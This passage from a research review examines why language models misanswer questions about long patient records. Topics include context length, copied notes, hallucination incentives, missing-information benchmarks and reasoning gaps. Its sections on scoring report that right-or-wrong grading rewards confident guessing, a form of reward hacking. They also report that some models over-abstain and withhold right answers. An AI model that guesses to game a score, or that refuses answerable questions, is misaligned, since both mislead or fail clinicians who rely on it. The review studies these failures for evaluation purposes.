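A long input can also reduce accuracy even when the model has found everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this on four kinds of short task: school math, multiple-choice exam questions, programming, and adding three numbers from a list of 50. They split each problem into the evidence and the question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start of the input, where models find text most easily. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation from the original as a failure.

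When essays were used as filler to lengthen the input to 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited the text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, about as often as with short inputs. Its accuracy on those questions still fell by 24.2%. Across tasks, much of the loss of accuracy appeared within the first 7,000 tokens, although the model accepts 128,000.

Du and colleagues report performance losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models that could retrieve all the evidence. The detailed results are weaker than this summary. The team measured exact recitation only for Llama and another small open model, Mistral-7B, so perfect retrieval is an assumption for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0. Some losses were also far below 13.9%. With 30,000 tokens of blank space added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on math, 1 on exam questions and none on the sums, while Gemini gained 6 points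 on math. Claude lost 6 points on math but 67.6 on exam questions. A gap that wide suggests that something besides length, such as refusals or badly formatted answers, may have contributed.

To test whether distraction explained the losses, the researchers removed it in stages. They replaced the essays with blank space, then moved the blank space in front of the evidence so that the evidence came right before the question. In the strictest version, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The table gives the results for the two open models.

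| Filler, about 30,000 tokens | What changes from the short version | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | Distracting text, more tokens and greater distance | 24.2% for Llama on exam questions |
| Blank space between evidence and question | More tokens and greater distance | 7% to 48%, depending on model and task |
| Blank space before the evidence | More tokens, but no added distance | Up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral |
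| Masked filler between evidence and question | Greater distance only | 7.9 to 50 points, depending on model and task |

Diluted attention can't be the only cause, because with masking the model divided its attention among the same tokens as in the short version, and only their positions had changed. Du and colleagues connect the loss to training, which gives models less practice with some positions than with others. Distance between the evidence and the question can't be the only cause either, since accuracy also fell when the evidence came right before the question. Both versions used small models, and the larger commercial models generally lost less in the blank-space test, so these figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy a hospital's current model would lose.

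To counter this loss, the researchers shorten the input in two steps. The model first recites the relevant evidence from the long text, then receives a new prompt with only that evidence and the question. On math problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Its score without filler was 70.6%, so recitation recovered 31 of the 35 points lost. Some of the gain was unrelated to length, because recitation also raised the score without filler to 76.2%.

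GPT-4o gained much less. On two question sets from RULER, an established test of long inputs, its largest improvement was from 68.4% to 72.4%, at 32,000 tokens. On the easier set at 128,000 tokens, recitation made no difference.

The method resembles the chain-of-thought prompt for the metformin question, which also begins by listing every mention of the drug, but it removes the record from the input before the model answers. The answer therefore depends on what the model recited. If the model recites the medication lists but misses the kidney clinic's note, the second prompt contains no sign that anyone stopped the drug.

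### What happens with medical notes

AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Medical Question Answering*, tested how extra notes affect models' answers to four question sets drawn from MIMIC records. Four open models answered each question with no notes, with only the notes that held the answer, with only the patient's other notes, and with all the notes. The table shows results for three of the models on EHRNoteQA, where a patient's full set of notes averaged about 9,000 tokens. The free-text columns give correctness scores out of 100, assigned by Qwen2.5-32B, which was also one of the models tested.

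| Notes supplied | Qwen2.5-7B, free text | Qwen2.5-32B, free text | QwQ-32B (reasoning model), free text | Qwen2.5-32B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 58.3% |
| Other notes only | 25.2 | 25.6 | 27.5 | 58.7% |
| All notes | 70.5 | 67.9 | 75.5 | 91.0% |
| Relevant notes only | 74.4 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 90.3% |

Adding the patient's other notes to the relevant ones lowered the free-text scores of three of the four models by 4 to 8 points. The questions were the same in both settings, so harder cases can't explain the drop. The fourth model, which has 7 billion parameters and medical training, scored about 2 points higher with all the notes. The extra notes made little difference on the two question sets with the shortest records, which averaged 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. Using passages selected by search often gave better scores than using the full record, though less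 so for questions about change over time.

Scores also tended to fall as records got longer. When given all notes, Qwen2.5-32B had a free-text score of 67.9 across EHRNoteQA and 62.5 on records of at least 8,000 tokens. This comparison is weaker evidence than the previous one because patients with longer records may also have more complicated histories.

Neither a larger model nor a reasoning model reliably solved the problem. With all the notes, Qwen2.5-32B beat the 7B version by 12 points on multiple choice, but it scored slightly lower in free text and lost more when the other notes were added to the relevant ones. The reasoning model had the highest free-text score on EHRNoteQA but trailed the smaller models on another free-text set.

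The multiple-choice test is also flawed. Without any notes, models chose the right answer up to 59% of the time, while random guessing among five options would give 20%. AlMannaa and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models had memorized the material in training. It seems at least as likely that the models could guess the answer from the options. The same models scored below 10 on the free-text version without notes, and a model that had memorized the patients' records should have done better. Either way, a multiple-choice score of 91% overstates how much the model took from the record.

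Earlier models were much more sensitive to the amount and order of information. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 and models derived from it on 2,400 MIMIC patients with one of four abdominal diseases. Changing only the order of the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports shifted accuracy by up to 18 points. The best order differed between diseases, so no single order would have solved the problem.

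These models often did best with the patient's history and a single type of test. Llama 2's accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when it received only the laboratory results. A doctor couldn't use this, because choosing the right test requires a good idea of the diagnosis. The models also often failed to identify laboratory values as high or low, even with the normal range beside them, so some of the harm from extra information may have come from misreading it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, reports that newer models are better at listing possible diagnoses, so the results from Hager's team are best read as a description of older models.

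### Copied text in real notes

Steinkamp and colleagues found that about half the words in the University of Pennsylvania's notes repeated earlier text. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports a similar share at another academic medical center, where the median redundancy of outpatient notes rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. In 2018, clinicians typed 29.4% of the text directly, while 55.9% came from templates and 14.7% was copied.

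Removing repeated text from clinical notes barely changed models' accuracy in a Stanford study, which suggests that repetition in itself does not do much harm. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) used software that deletes template text and keeps only the first instance of each copied passage. In a sample of 1,000 patients, it shortened the records by 47.3%, or about 220,000 tokens per patient on average. The researchers then had models extract facts from the original and shortened notes of liver-transplant and obstetric patients. Shortening the notes changed average accuracy on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1, by between −0.009 and +0.004.

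This result is evidence against a large general effect of duplication. It is less informative about outdated text, because many of the facts rarely reverse, such as whether a transplant patient had a particular other disease. Deleting copies would help with the invented patient, since it would leave the 2019 medication list and remove the later copies. But if a doctor restarted a drug and recorded this only by pasting the old list back in, the software would delete the evidence of the restart.

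Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, added repetition to the records of 300 MIMIC hospital stays. Copied human text barely changed the summaries that models wrote, even when it filled half the record. Summary notes written by another model did modest harm. When they filled half the record, the main model's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of copied snippets. Rewording copied notes without changing their content had almost no effect, so the harm came from the content of the AI-written notes, not their style.

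A single sentence could also affect the output. Liu's team edited one passage in a record to mention a diagnosis as possible but unconfirmed. The diagnosis reappeared in 16% to 25% of the main model's summaries, depending on how closely it was related to the patient's main illness, and was almost always still described as possible. A clinician reviewed 24 of the edits and judged only 14 to be unsupported by the record, so some of the repeated diagnoses were reasonable.

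### Two copied lists against one decision

In the invented patient's record, one note from the kidney clinic stops metformin, but three medication lists include it: the original from 2019 and two later copies. Suppose the model is asked whether the patient takes metformin now, and attention gives each of the four mentions the same score. The three lists then get 75% of the weight across these mentions, including 50% for the two copies, and the clinic's note gets 25%. To match the three lists combined, the note would need a score about 1.1 higher than each list's, because exp(1.1) is roughly 3. Its score might instead be lower, since a heading such as "Current medications" resembles the question more closely than a sentence about kidney function does.

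This calculation is a simplification, because a model doesn't count attention weights as votes. Later layers can combine "metformin" with "stopped" and give the pair a large influence on the answer. The order of the notes also helps, because a token can draw only on tokens before it. The two copies come after the 2023 decision and can use information from it, which the 2019 list comes too early to do.

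The tests with changing values support only part of this account. They show that older values can displace the right one, but that models usually succeed when there are only three values. Two copied lists may therefore do little harm to a good model, though a list pasted into fifty notes may do much more. The latest value in those tests was also always correct, whereas the latest mention of metformin is an outdated copy.

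None of these studies measured how often copied lists in real records cause models to report a stopped drug as current. Liu's team copied text from the same hospital stay, some of it deliberately from recent notes, and scored the summaries as a whole. A direct test would take real records in which a clinician stopped a drug and add different numbers of outdated lists after the note recording the change, with neutral text to keep the length constant. If errors rose with each added list, that would suggest repetition was the cause. If one list caused as many errors as ten, it would be more likely that the model relies on whatever comes last.

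## Why a model answers when the record is silent

Unlike metformin, penicillin never appears in the invented patient's notes, so a model has no outdated passage to copy. If it still answers that the patient is not allergic, the answer comes from patterns in its weights. A model could make this error even after reading every note correctly.

### Why training and grading favor a guess

The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at OpenAI. It argues that both stages of a model's training encourage guessing.

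In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai's team proves that this leads to false statements even when the text contains no errors. The proof uses the model's probabilities to sort statements into true and false, counting the likely ones as true. The model's rate of false statements must be at least roughly twice the error rate of this sorting. Sorting fails for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A patient's allergies are similar, because little else in the file predicts them and the file was normally not in the training text.

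Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers compare models by test scores, and most tests mark answers only as right or wrong. Of ten popular tests reviewed in the 2025 paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

Suppose a model's best guess has a 25% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong marking, the expected scores are:

- guessing: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25
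- abstaining: 0

Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining here, as it would with any chance of being right above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, the guess is worth 0.25 − 0.75L, so abstaining is better when L is greater than 1/3. With a penalty of one point, for example, the guess is worth −0.5. In general, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

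A follow-up experiment shows how right-or-wrong marking can make a useful remedy look harmful. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,326 factual questions. The remedy was to have each model answer twice, judge whether its answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

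| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

All four models gave fewer right answers with the check, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. The check is therefore worthwhile for GPT-5 if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, and for Gemini 3 Pro if it does more than about half as much. The check would help less with the penicillin question, because it catches guesses that vary, and a model that gives the same unsupported "no allergy" twice would pass.

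### Objections to the incentive argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that hallucination comes from the transformer's design and that no scoring rule can remove it. In their view, a transformer only continues text and has no internal measure of its own knowledge, so it cannot learn when to abstain. As evidence, they report that a separate program prevented all false answers by checking a model's claims against a structured set of facts and forcing the model to abstain when a claim failed.

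An outside checker can succeed even if models have a useful signal of their own, and there is evidence that at least one does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemma 27B predicted when it would abstain, even without instructions about a threshold. The model tended to keep answering until its confidence fell below about 39%, which is far too low a threshold for a question about drug allergies. Ackermann and Emanuilov also agree with Kalai's team more than they suggest, since the team's 2025 paper attributes the first errors to text prediction and their persistence to incentives.

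A narrower criticism is that nobody knows how large the incentive effect is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but don't separate them in an experiment. Changing the tests would also leave other pressures in place. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models used as judges sometimes mark fluent errors as correct.

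Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* also raises a commercial objection, predicting that users would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their queries. This is less of a problem in a hospital, where a doctor who learns that the record lacks allergy information can ask the patient.

Another reason the proposal fits clinical records imperfectly is that it rewards answers that are probably true, whether or not the record supports them. Suppose 90% of similar patients have no penicillin allergy. With a penalty of 3, the answer "not allergic" has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. A model that followed the scoring rule perfectly would give this answer for every such patient, including the 10% who are allergic. To prevent this, a test would need to set the penalty above 9 or to mark answers by whether the record supports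 them.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that current abstention methods don't distinguish between information missing from the question and a gap in the model's knowledge or reasoning. "I don't know" could mean either, but a reader can check the claim "not documented" against the record.

### Three answers to the penicillin question

A model might give any of three short answers about the invented patient, and they make different claims.

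| Answer | What it claims | What the record would need to contain | Supported here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No allergy" | The patient can take penicillin without an allergic reaction | Evidence such as a negative allergy test | No |
| "No known allergy" | Someone asked or checked, and found no allergy | A note of that inquiry and its result | No |
| "Not documented" | The record has no information on the question | Nothing about penicillin or drug allergies in general | Yes |

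"No allergy" is still a faithfulness error even if the patient later turns out to tolerate penicillin. In a medical chart, the more cautious-sounding "no known allergy" normally means that someone asked about allergies and none were reported, though in everyday speech it could mean only that nobody knows of one. A prescriber who reads it in a chart may reasonably decide not to ask again.

Typical chart wording makes both errors more likely. "No known drug allergies", often shortened to NKDA, is a stock phrase in clinical notes, so a model writing an allergy line is likely to produce it. A summary template with the heading "Allergies:" calls for an entry even when there is nothing to report. Clinicians also shorten "no known allergies" to "no allergies", which states the result of an inquiry as a fact about the patient. A question such as "Is the patient allergic to penicillin?" similarly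 invites a yes or a no.

A hurried reader could take an accurate answer such as "No penicillin allergy is documented" to mean that the patient has none. "The notes contain no information about drug allergies" is harder to misunderstand.

### Tests in which the answer is missing

*LongHealth* tests whether models notice that information is missing. Adams, Busch and colleagues (2025) wrote a record of 5,090 to 6,754 words for each of 20 fictional patients, and 400 multiple-choice questions about the records. The questions cover extracting facts, handling negation and sorting information. The first two of the benchmark's three tasks mainly require finding information in one or more patients' documents. In the third, the documents lack the answer and the model has to recognize this.

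Adams and colleagues tested eleven open models that accept at least 16,000 tokens, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-4-Scout had the highest accuracy, particularly at finding information. All twelve models struggled to identify missing information, and the team concluded that they were not reliable enough for clinical use. The models struggled even though a multiple-choice test has to offer an option such as "cannot be answered", a hint that a doctor's free-text question usually doesn't give.

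Newer models do well on the first two tasks. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a collection of medical tests. Average scores on these two tasks were 0.829 and 0.802 out of 1. Large open models reached about 0.87, while the smallest scored between 0.57 and 0.70. These scores mostly measure fact-finding, so they are weak evidence that current models would handle the penicillin question better than the models of 2025.

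LongHealth's records are also short compared with many real ones. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) uses 100 patient timelines built from de-identified hospital records, averaging 74,512 tokens each. It is designed to test whether models can combine evidence from many admissions and abstain when the record lacks support, which the paper says earlier tests did not do directly. In its first experiments, neither larger models nor medical models closed the gap in reasoning across admissions.

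### Concluding before asking for the evidence

The tests above give a model a fixed set of documents. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) instead made models request the information they needed. A blood cancer specialist invented 20 complex cases, each with three rounds: a first outpatient visit, a hospital workup and a final stage with detailed laboratory results. At each turn, a model could request one more item or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

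The 32 models requested progressively fewer items, and in the last round they left most of the available information unseen.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Diagnoses fully correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

In round 3, the models failed to request information that can determine the choice of therapy, including molecular tests, chromosome analyses and data on how the patient had responded to treatment. They nearly always reached a conclusion anyway, completing 1,896 of 1,920 possible rounds. In the last round, they did so without requesting about three-quarters of the available information. Of the final diagnoses, 46.8% were only partly correct and 11.6% were wrong. The test did not let models decline to diagnose, so these figures show how early they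 stop requesting information, but not whether they would abstain if they could.

Early mistakes often persisted. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly correct, 212 were still not fully correct at the end. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred from two of a patient's drugs that he had HIV, and kept coming back to Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with the virus. The patient was HIV-negative and was taking the drugs to prevent infection after a transplant. His lymphoma had returned.

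However, when Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the written reasoning of 17 models, it seldom found that they had invented clinical findings. They more often accepted the first plausible explanation or settled on a diagnosis too early. When information is missing, a model may therefore draw an unjustified conclusion from real facts, which is harder to spot than a made-up test result.

Models that obtained more of the available information were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), though this may be partly because better models both request more information and reason better. A good doctor orders only the tests that could change a decision, so requesting everything isn't ideal. All 20 cases were difficult and came from a single specialty, so models may stop less prematurely in routine care.

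### Telling a model to say "not documented"

Models sometimes guess even when told that they may decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

An instruction to abstain when unsure can make small models abstain far too often. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia questions. When the prompt told them to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so the rate depended on the suggested wording and hardly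 at all on the level of risk.

To test whether the models simply couldn't judge their chances of being right, Moon also gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct. They still barely adjusted their choices to the threshold, averaging 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the rule) to 1 (following it exactly).

By abstaining, the models withheld many right answers. When Moon told them never to abstain, they answered between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly. A model that could answer 50 of 100 questions correctly but replies to only 9 withholds at least 41 right answers. Some of those would have been lucky guesses that a cautious model should withhold, but a doctor would have little use for a tool that declined nine questions in ten.

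Larger models tend to make the opposite mistake and answer too often. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, stating a one-point penalty in the prompt raised all four models' scores by 0.03 to 0.20 points per question. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. Larger models can also be too cautious, though. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

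Software outside the model can enforce a threshold more consistently. Moon had each model estimate the probability that its answer was correct, adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers, and withheld answers whose estimates fell below the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this method beat the "I abstain" instruction when the estimates were adjusted using the same questions as the test. At a 75% threshold, it did worse than the instruction when they were adjusted using a different set of trivia questions. A hospital would therefore probably have to adjust the estimates using its own records.

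These rates may not carry over to clinical records, because trivia questions test what a model has stored in its weights, while a correct "not documented" depends on how well the model has searched the text. A wrong "not documented" can also be dangerous. Suppose one of the sixty notes did mention a rash after amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. A model that looked only for the word "penicillin" might report that nothing was documented, and the doctor might prescribe a related drug. This risk probably grows with the length of the record, since a model can more easily miss a passage in a long input.

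A fair test of the instruction would therefore mix questions that the record answers with questions that it doesn't, and report the two error rates separately. Suppose a hospital uses 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones. Without the instruction, a model gets 76 of the answerable questions and 6 of the unanswerable ones right. With it, the model gets 66 and 16 right. Its accuracy is 82% both times, but the instruction has replaced ten invented answers with ten wrongly withheld ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the questions, since withholding a recorded allergy could do more harm than inventing a minor detail.

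## Whether the failure lies in medical knowledge or in reasoning

A model can find every relevant note and still answer wrongly, either because it lacks a medical fact or because it draws the wrong conclusion from the facts it has. Adding a guideline to the prompt can supply a missing fact, but it does little when the model already has the fact and fails to use it.

### Three skills behind one answer

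In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) name three skills that answering a medical question requires: recalling knowledge that the text doesn't contain, comprehending the text, and drawing inferences from both. The table applies these skills to the question of whether the invented patient takes metformin now.

| Skill | What the question requires | How a model could fail |
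|---|---|---|
| Recall | Knowing that doctors should not give metformin when eGFR is below 30 | It sees no conflict between an eGFR of 25 and a list that includes metformin |
| Comprehension | Reading that the kidney clinic stopped the drug in 2023 | It takes the clinic's note to mean a lower dose |
| Inference | Concluding that the later lists are copies and not evidence of a restart | It reports the newest list as current |

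These skills depend on each other. The eGFR rule gives grounds for doubting the later lists, so a model that lacks it can make an error that looks like poor inference. Studies also draw the boundaries between these skills differently. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) uses only two categories, knowledge recall and clinical reasoning, and counts combining findings across a patient's story as reasoning. An error that one study counts as a misreading may therefore count as a reasoning error in another.

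### An early count of 50 reasoning chains

Liévin's team tested InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, on questions from the US medical licensing exam averaging 117 words. They prompted the model to reason step by step. A medical expert on the team then read 50 of the resulting chains of reasoning and noted, for each skill, whether the chain contained at least one success and whether it contained at least one failure.

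InstructGPT answered 34 of the 50 questions wrongly. The expert found a reasoning error in 86% of those 34 chains of thought, wrong or insufficient knowledge in 74% and a misreading in 50%. At least 20 chains had both a reasoning error and a knowledge failure. The counts don't show which came first, and a wrong fact early in a chain can cause a bad inference later. So although reasoning errors were the most common, they may not have caused the most wrong answers.

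The expert also found correctly recalled knowledge in 65% of the wrong chains and a sound reasoning step in 59%. In 47% of the wrong chains, the model never narrowed its choice to one option. Of the 16 chains that led to correct answers, four contained a knowledge failure and two a reasoning error.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It used one annotator and short questions. InstructGPT scored about 46% on the full exam set, while GPT-4 scored 86.1% a year later.

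### Testing the fact and the inference separately

A more direct approach is to test whether a model accepts a medical fact, and then whether it uses that fact in a related problem. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas did this in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (August 2025), using short items modeled on clinical trial reports and patient notes. Each item has a premise and a statement, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the statement (makes it certain), contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled "neutral").

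The items belong to four families of ten. Each item also has two true-or-false probes about the fact it depends on, one that applies the fact correctly and one that misapplies it. The table gives an example from each family, with average accuracy calculated from the published scores.

| Family | Example | Accuracy on tasks | Accuracy on probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment, with no comparison group. Does the drug speed up healing? | 0.46 | 0.93 |
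| Compositional grounding | A patient with poor kidney function takes a high dose of metformin. Should she benefit? | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Epistemic verification | Symptoms and a urine culture indicate an infection, but the physician blames a pulled muscle. Does the patient have a urinary infection? | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Risk state abstraction | In a trial, 20 of 70 patients had pain at the injection site and 3 had heart attacks. Was the pain the greatest risk? | 0.09 | 0.86 |

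Six models (o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama 3.2 3B) answered each item ten times with a direct prompt and ten times with a step-by-step prompt. Jullien and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 0.918 on the probes and 0.25 on the tasks, although the task scores in their table average about 0.21. Random guessing would give 0.5 on the probes and 0.33 on the tasks.

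The models were also consistent, giving their most common label for an item 87% of the time on average. The team concludes that the models have the relevant knowledge but use crude shortcuts instead of reasoning with it, such as treating the most frequent side effect as the most dangerous. In the team's view, larger models won't fix this, because the models lack an internal structure for combining facts.

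### The metformin item

One of the compositional items resembles the invented patient. In its premise, a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease and an eGFR of 25 takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The statement is that the treatment will improve her blood sugar control, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term.

According to the template, the correct label is "contradiction". In patients with an eGFR below 30, metformin greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Models almost always accepted the true probe, which describes this risk. On the task itself, one response cited the danger and gave the label "contradiction". Another gave "neutral", on the grounds that metformin is commonly used to control blood sugar but is not known to protect the kidneys.

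Jullien's team interprets the second response as a failure to combine facts. The model checks that metformin suits diabetes and that the dose is ordinary, but does not assess the drug, dose and kidney function together. The omission is serious because a doctor reading the response would get no warning.

The label itself is debatable, however. The team defines a contradiction as a pair of sentences that cannot both be true in any possible situation. "Neutral" is a reasonable answer under that definition, because an unsafe drug can still lower blood sugar and nothing in the premise makes the other two benefits impossible. "Contradiction" is right only if we add the rule that a patient should expect no benefit from a treatment that is unsafe for her. That rule isn't in the prompt, so a model could recognize the danger and still choose "neutral".

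### How much of the gap comes from the labels

The causal items have a more obvious problem. Their template labels a statement "contradiction" when it claims that a drug works and the premise has no comparison group. Yet the paper praises a response to the wound-healing item that chose "neutral" because the evidence couldn't settle the question. "Neutral" also fits the paper's definition better, since the drug might well work. If the scoring followed the template, models lost points for the answer that the paper treats as correct.

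Differences between the two prompts could also widen the gap. The probe prompt includes an instruction to use "established medical knowledge". The task prompt requests only the relationship between the statement and the premise. It doesn't mention medical knowledge or define the three labels, so a model could reasonably treat the task as a question about wording.

The probes are also easier because they state the fact that the model would otherwise have to recall. For example, a model only has to agree that metformin is dangerous at an eGFR below 30, not notice the danger unprompted. A high probe score therefore shows that a model can recognize a fact, but not that it will recall the fact when reading a record.

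Accuracy below 0.33, the level of guessing, fits either explanation. A model that consistently applies a bad shortcut would score that low, and so would a model that reasons well but uses a different definition of "contradiction" from the test's designers. The small number of items adds uncertainty. If a model gets five of ten items right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Repeating each item ten times doesn't help much, because it adds no new items.

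Some of the answers are wrong however the labels are interpreted. In the urinary infection item, the premise includes fever, flank pain, painful urination and a positive culture. One response acknowledged this evidence but chose "contradiction" because the physician had suggested another cause. In the side-effect item, a response accepted injection-site pain as the greatest risk because it had the highest percentage.

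*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, a follow-up by Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), suggests how much the unstated rules matter. It doubled the test to 20 items per family and used a system that identifies an item's family, applies a written decision rule for that family, and checks and corrects the answer. Gemini's accuracy on causal items rose from 67.7% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt to 98.0% with this system. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on compositional items rose from 26.3% to 48.0%, and to 90.0% when the researchers also gave the system each item's family.

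These gains show that the models could often reach the expected answer once they had the rule. But the rules explain both how to reason and which label to choose, so the gains could come from better reasoning, a better understanding of the labels, or both. Weaker models still scored poorly even with the right family and its rule. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 25% on compositional items and 30% on risk items. The results were also inconsistent. GPT-4o's score on risk items fell from 70.7% to 35.0% when the researchers supplied the correct family.

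No one can calculate from the published averages how much of the original gap the labels created. A count of which wrong labels the models chose would help, since "neutral" in place of "contradiction" is often defensible and "entailment" usually isn't. Doctors could also answer the same items with the same prompt. If they scored far below 90% too, the labels would largely explain the gap. For now, the study is good evidence that models sometimes fail to use facts they can recognize, but its estimate of the gap is unreliable.

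### A smaller gap on exam questions

*MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026), a much larger test, found a far smaller difference. It uses 32,603 questions from French medical exams. GPT-4o labelled each one as "understanding", which mainly tests recall, or "reasoning", which takes several steps. A manual check of 858 labels found 8.4% to be wrong. Across all models and question formats, scores averaged 5.12 points lower on reasoning questions than on understanding questions.

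The table shows how many points lower the models scored on reasoning questions in each format. For GPT-4o and o3, the gaps on the two multiple-choice formats are calculated from their published scores.

| Format | All models | Ordinary models | Reasoning models | GPT-4o | o3 (reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 3.90 | 5.49 | 2.15 | 10.41 | 4.13 |
| Several correct options | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.02 | 9.11 | 5.83 |
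| Short free-text answer | 7.54 | 7.79 | 7.29 | 13.66 | 8.33 |

On multiple choice, the gap for reasoning models was less than half that for ordinary models, but it was almost as large on free text, the format closest to a doctor's question about a record. The averages for reasoning models are somewhat misleading because several small ones reached the 8,192-token limit before they finished reasoning. Those models scored below random guessing on both kinds of question, which left little room for a gap. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 is more informative because both are strong OpenAI models. The gap was smaller for o3 in every format but never disappeared.

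Reasoning questions also tend to be longer. Among the questions with one correct option, 83% of the reasoning questions included a clinical scenario, compared with 19% of the understanding questions. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difficulty of comprehending a scenario of about 100 words.

These results don't support the view that models have nearly all the knowledge they need. On questions with one correct option, o3 got 25% of the understanding questions and 29% of the reasoning questions wrong. Even if it did as well on reasoning questions as on understanding ones, most of its errors would remain. The test set overstates how often o3 would fail on typical exam questions, because Bazoge kept a multiple-choice question only if three small models had all answered it wrong.

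### Putting events in order

Exam questions usually describe a patient at one point in time, whereas a record covers years. To say what is true now, a model has to work out when each event happened and whether a later event changed the situation. Reasoning may fail most often at this step. A physician audit in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* traced 64% to 72% of the remaining errors to causal or temporal reasoning.

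Few tests measure this skill directly, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) divides the skill into four parts: keeping to the period the question covers, detecting trends, putting events in the right order, and connecting the course of an illness to treatment decisions.

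Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction*, tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks:

- writing a discharge summary from the last 24 or 48 hours of data before discharge, which averaged about 500 and 1,940 tokens;
- writing the assessment and plan in a daily progress note, with inputs of up to about 10,000 tokens;
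- predicting whether a patient would receive one of six diagnoses within a year of discharge, from tables averaging 1,989 tokens.

The first two tasks used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC database. The third used coded records from Stanford.

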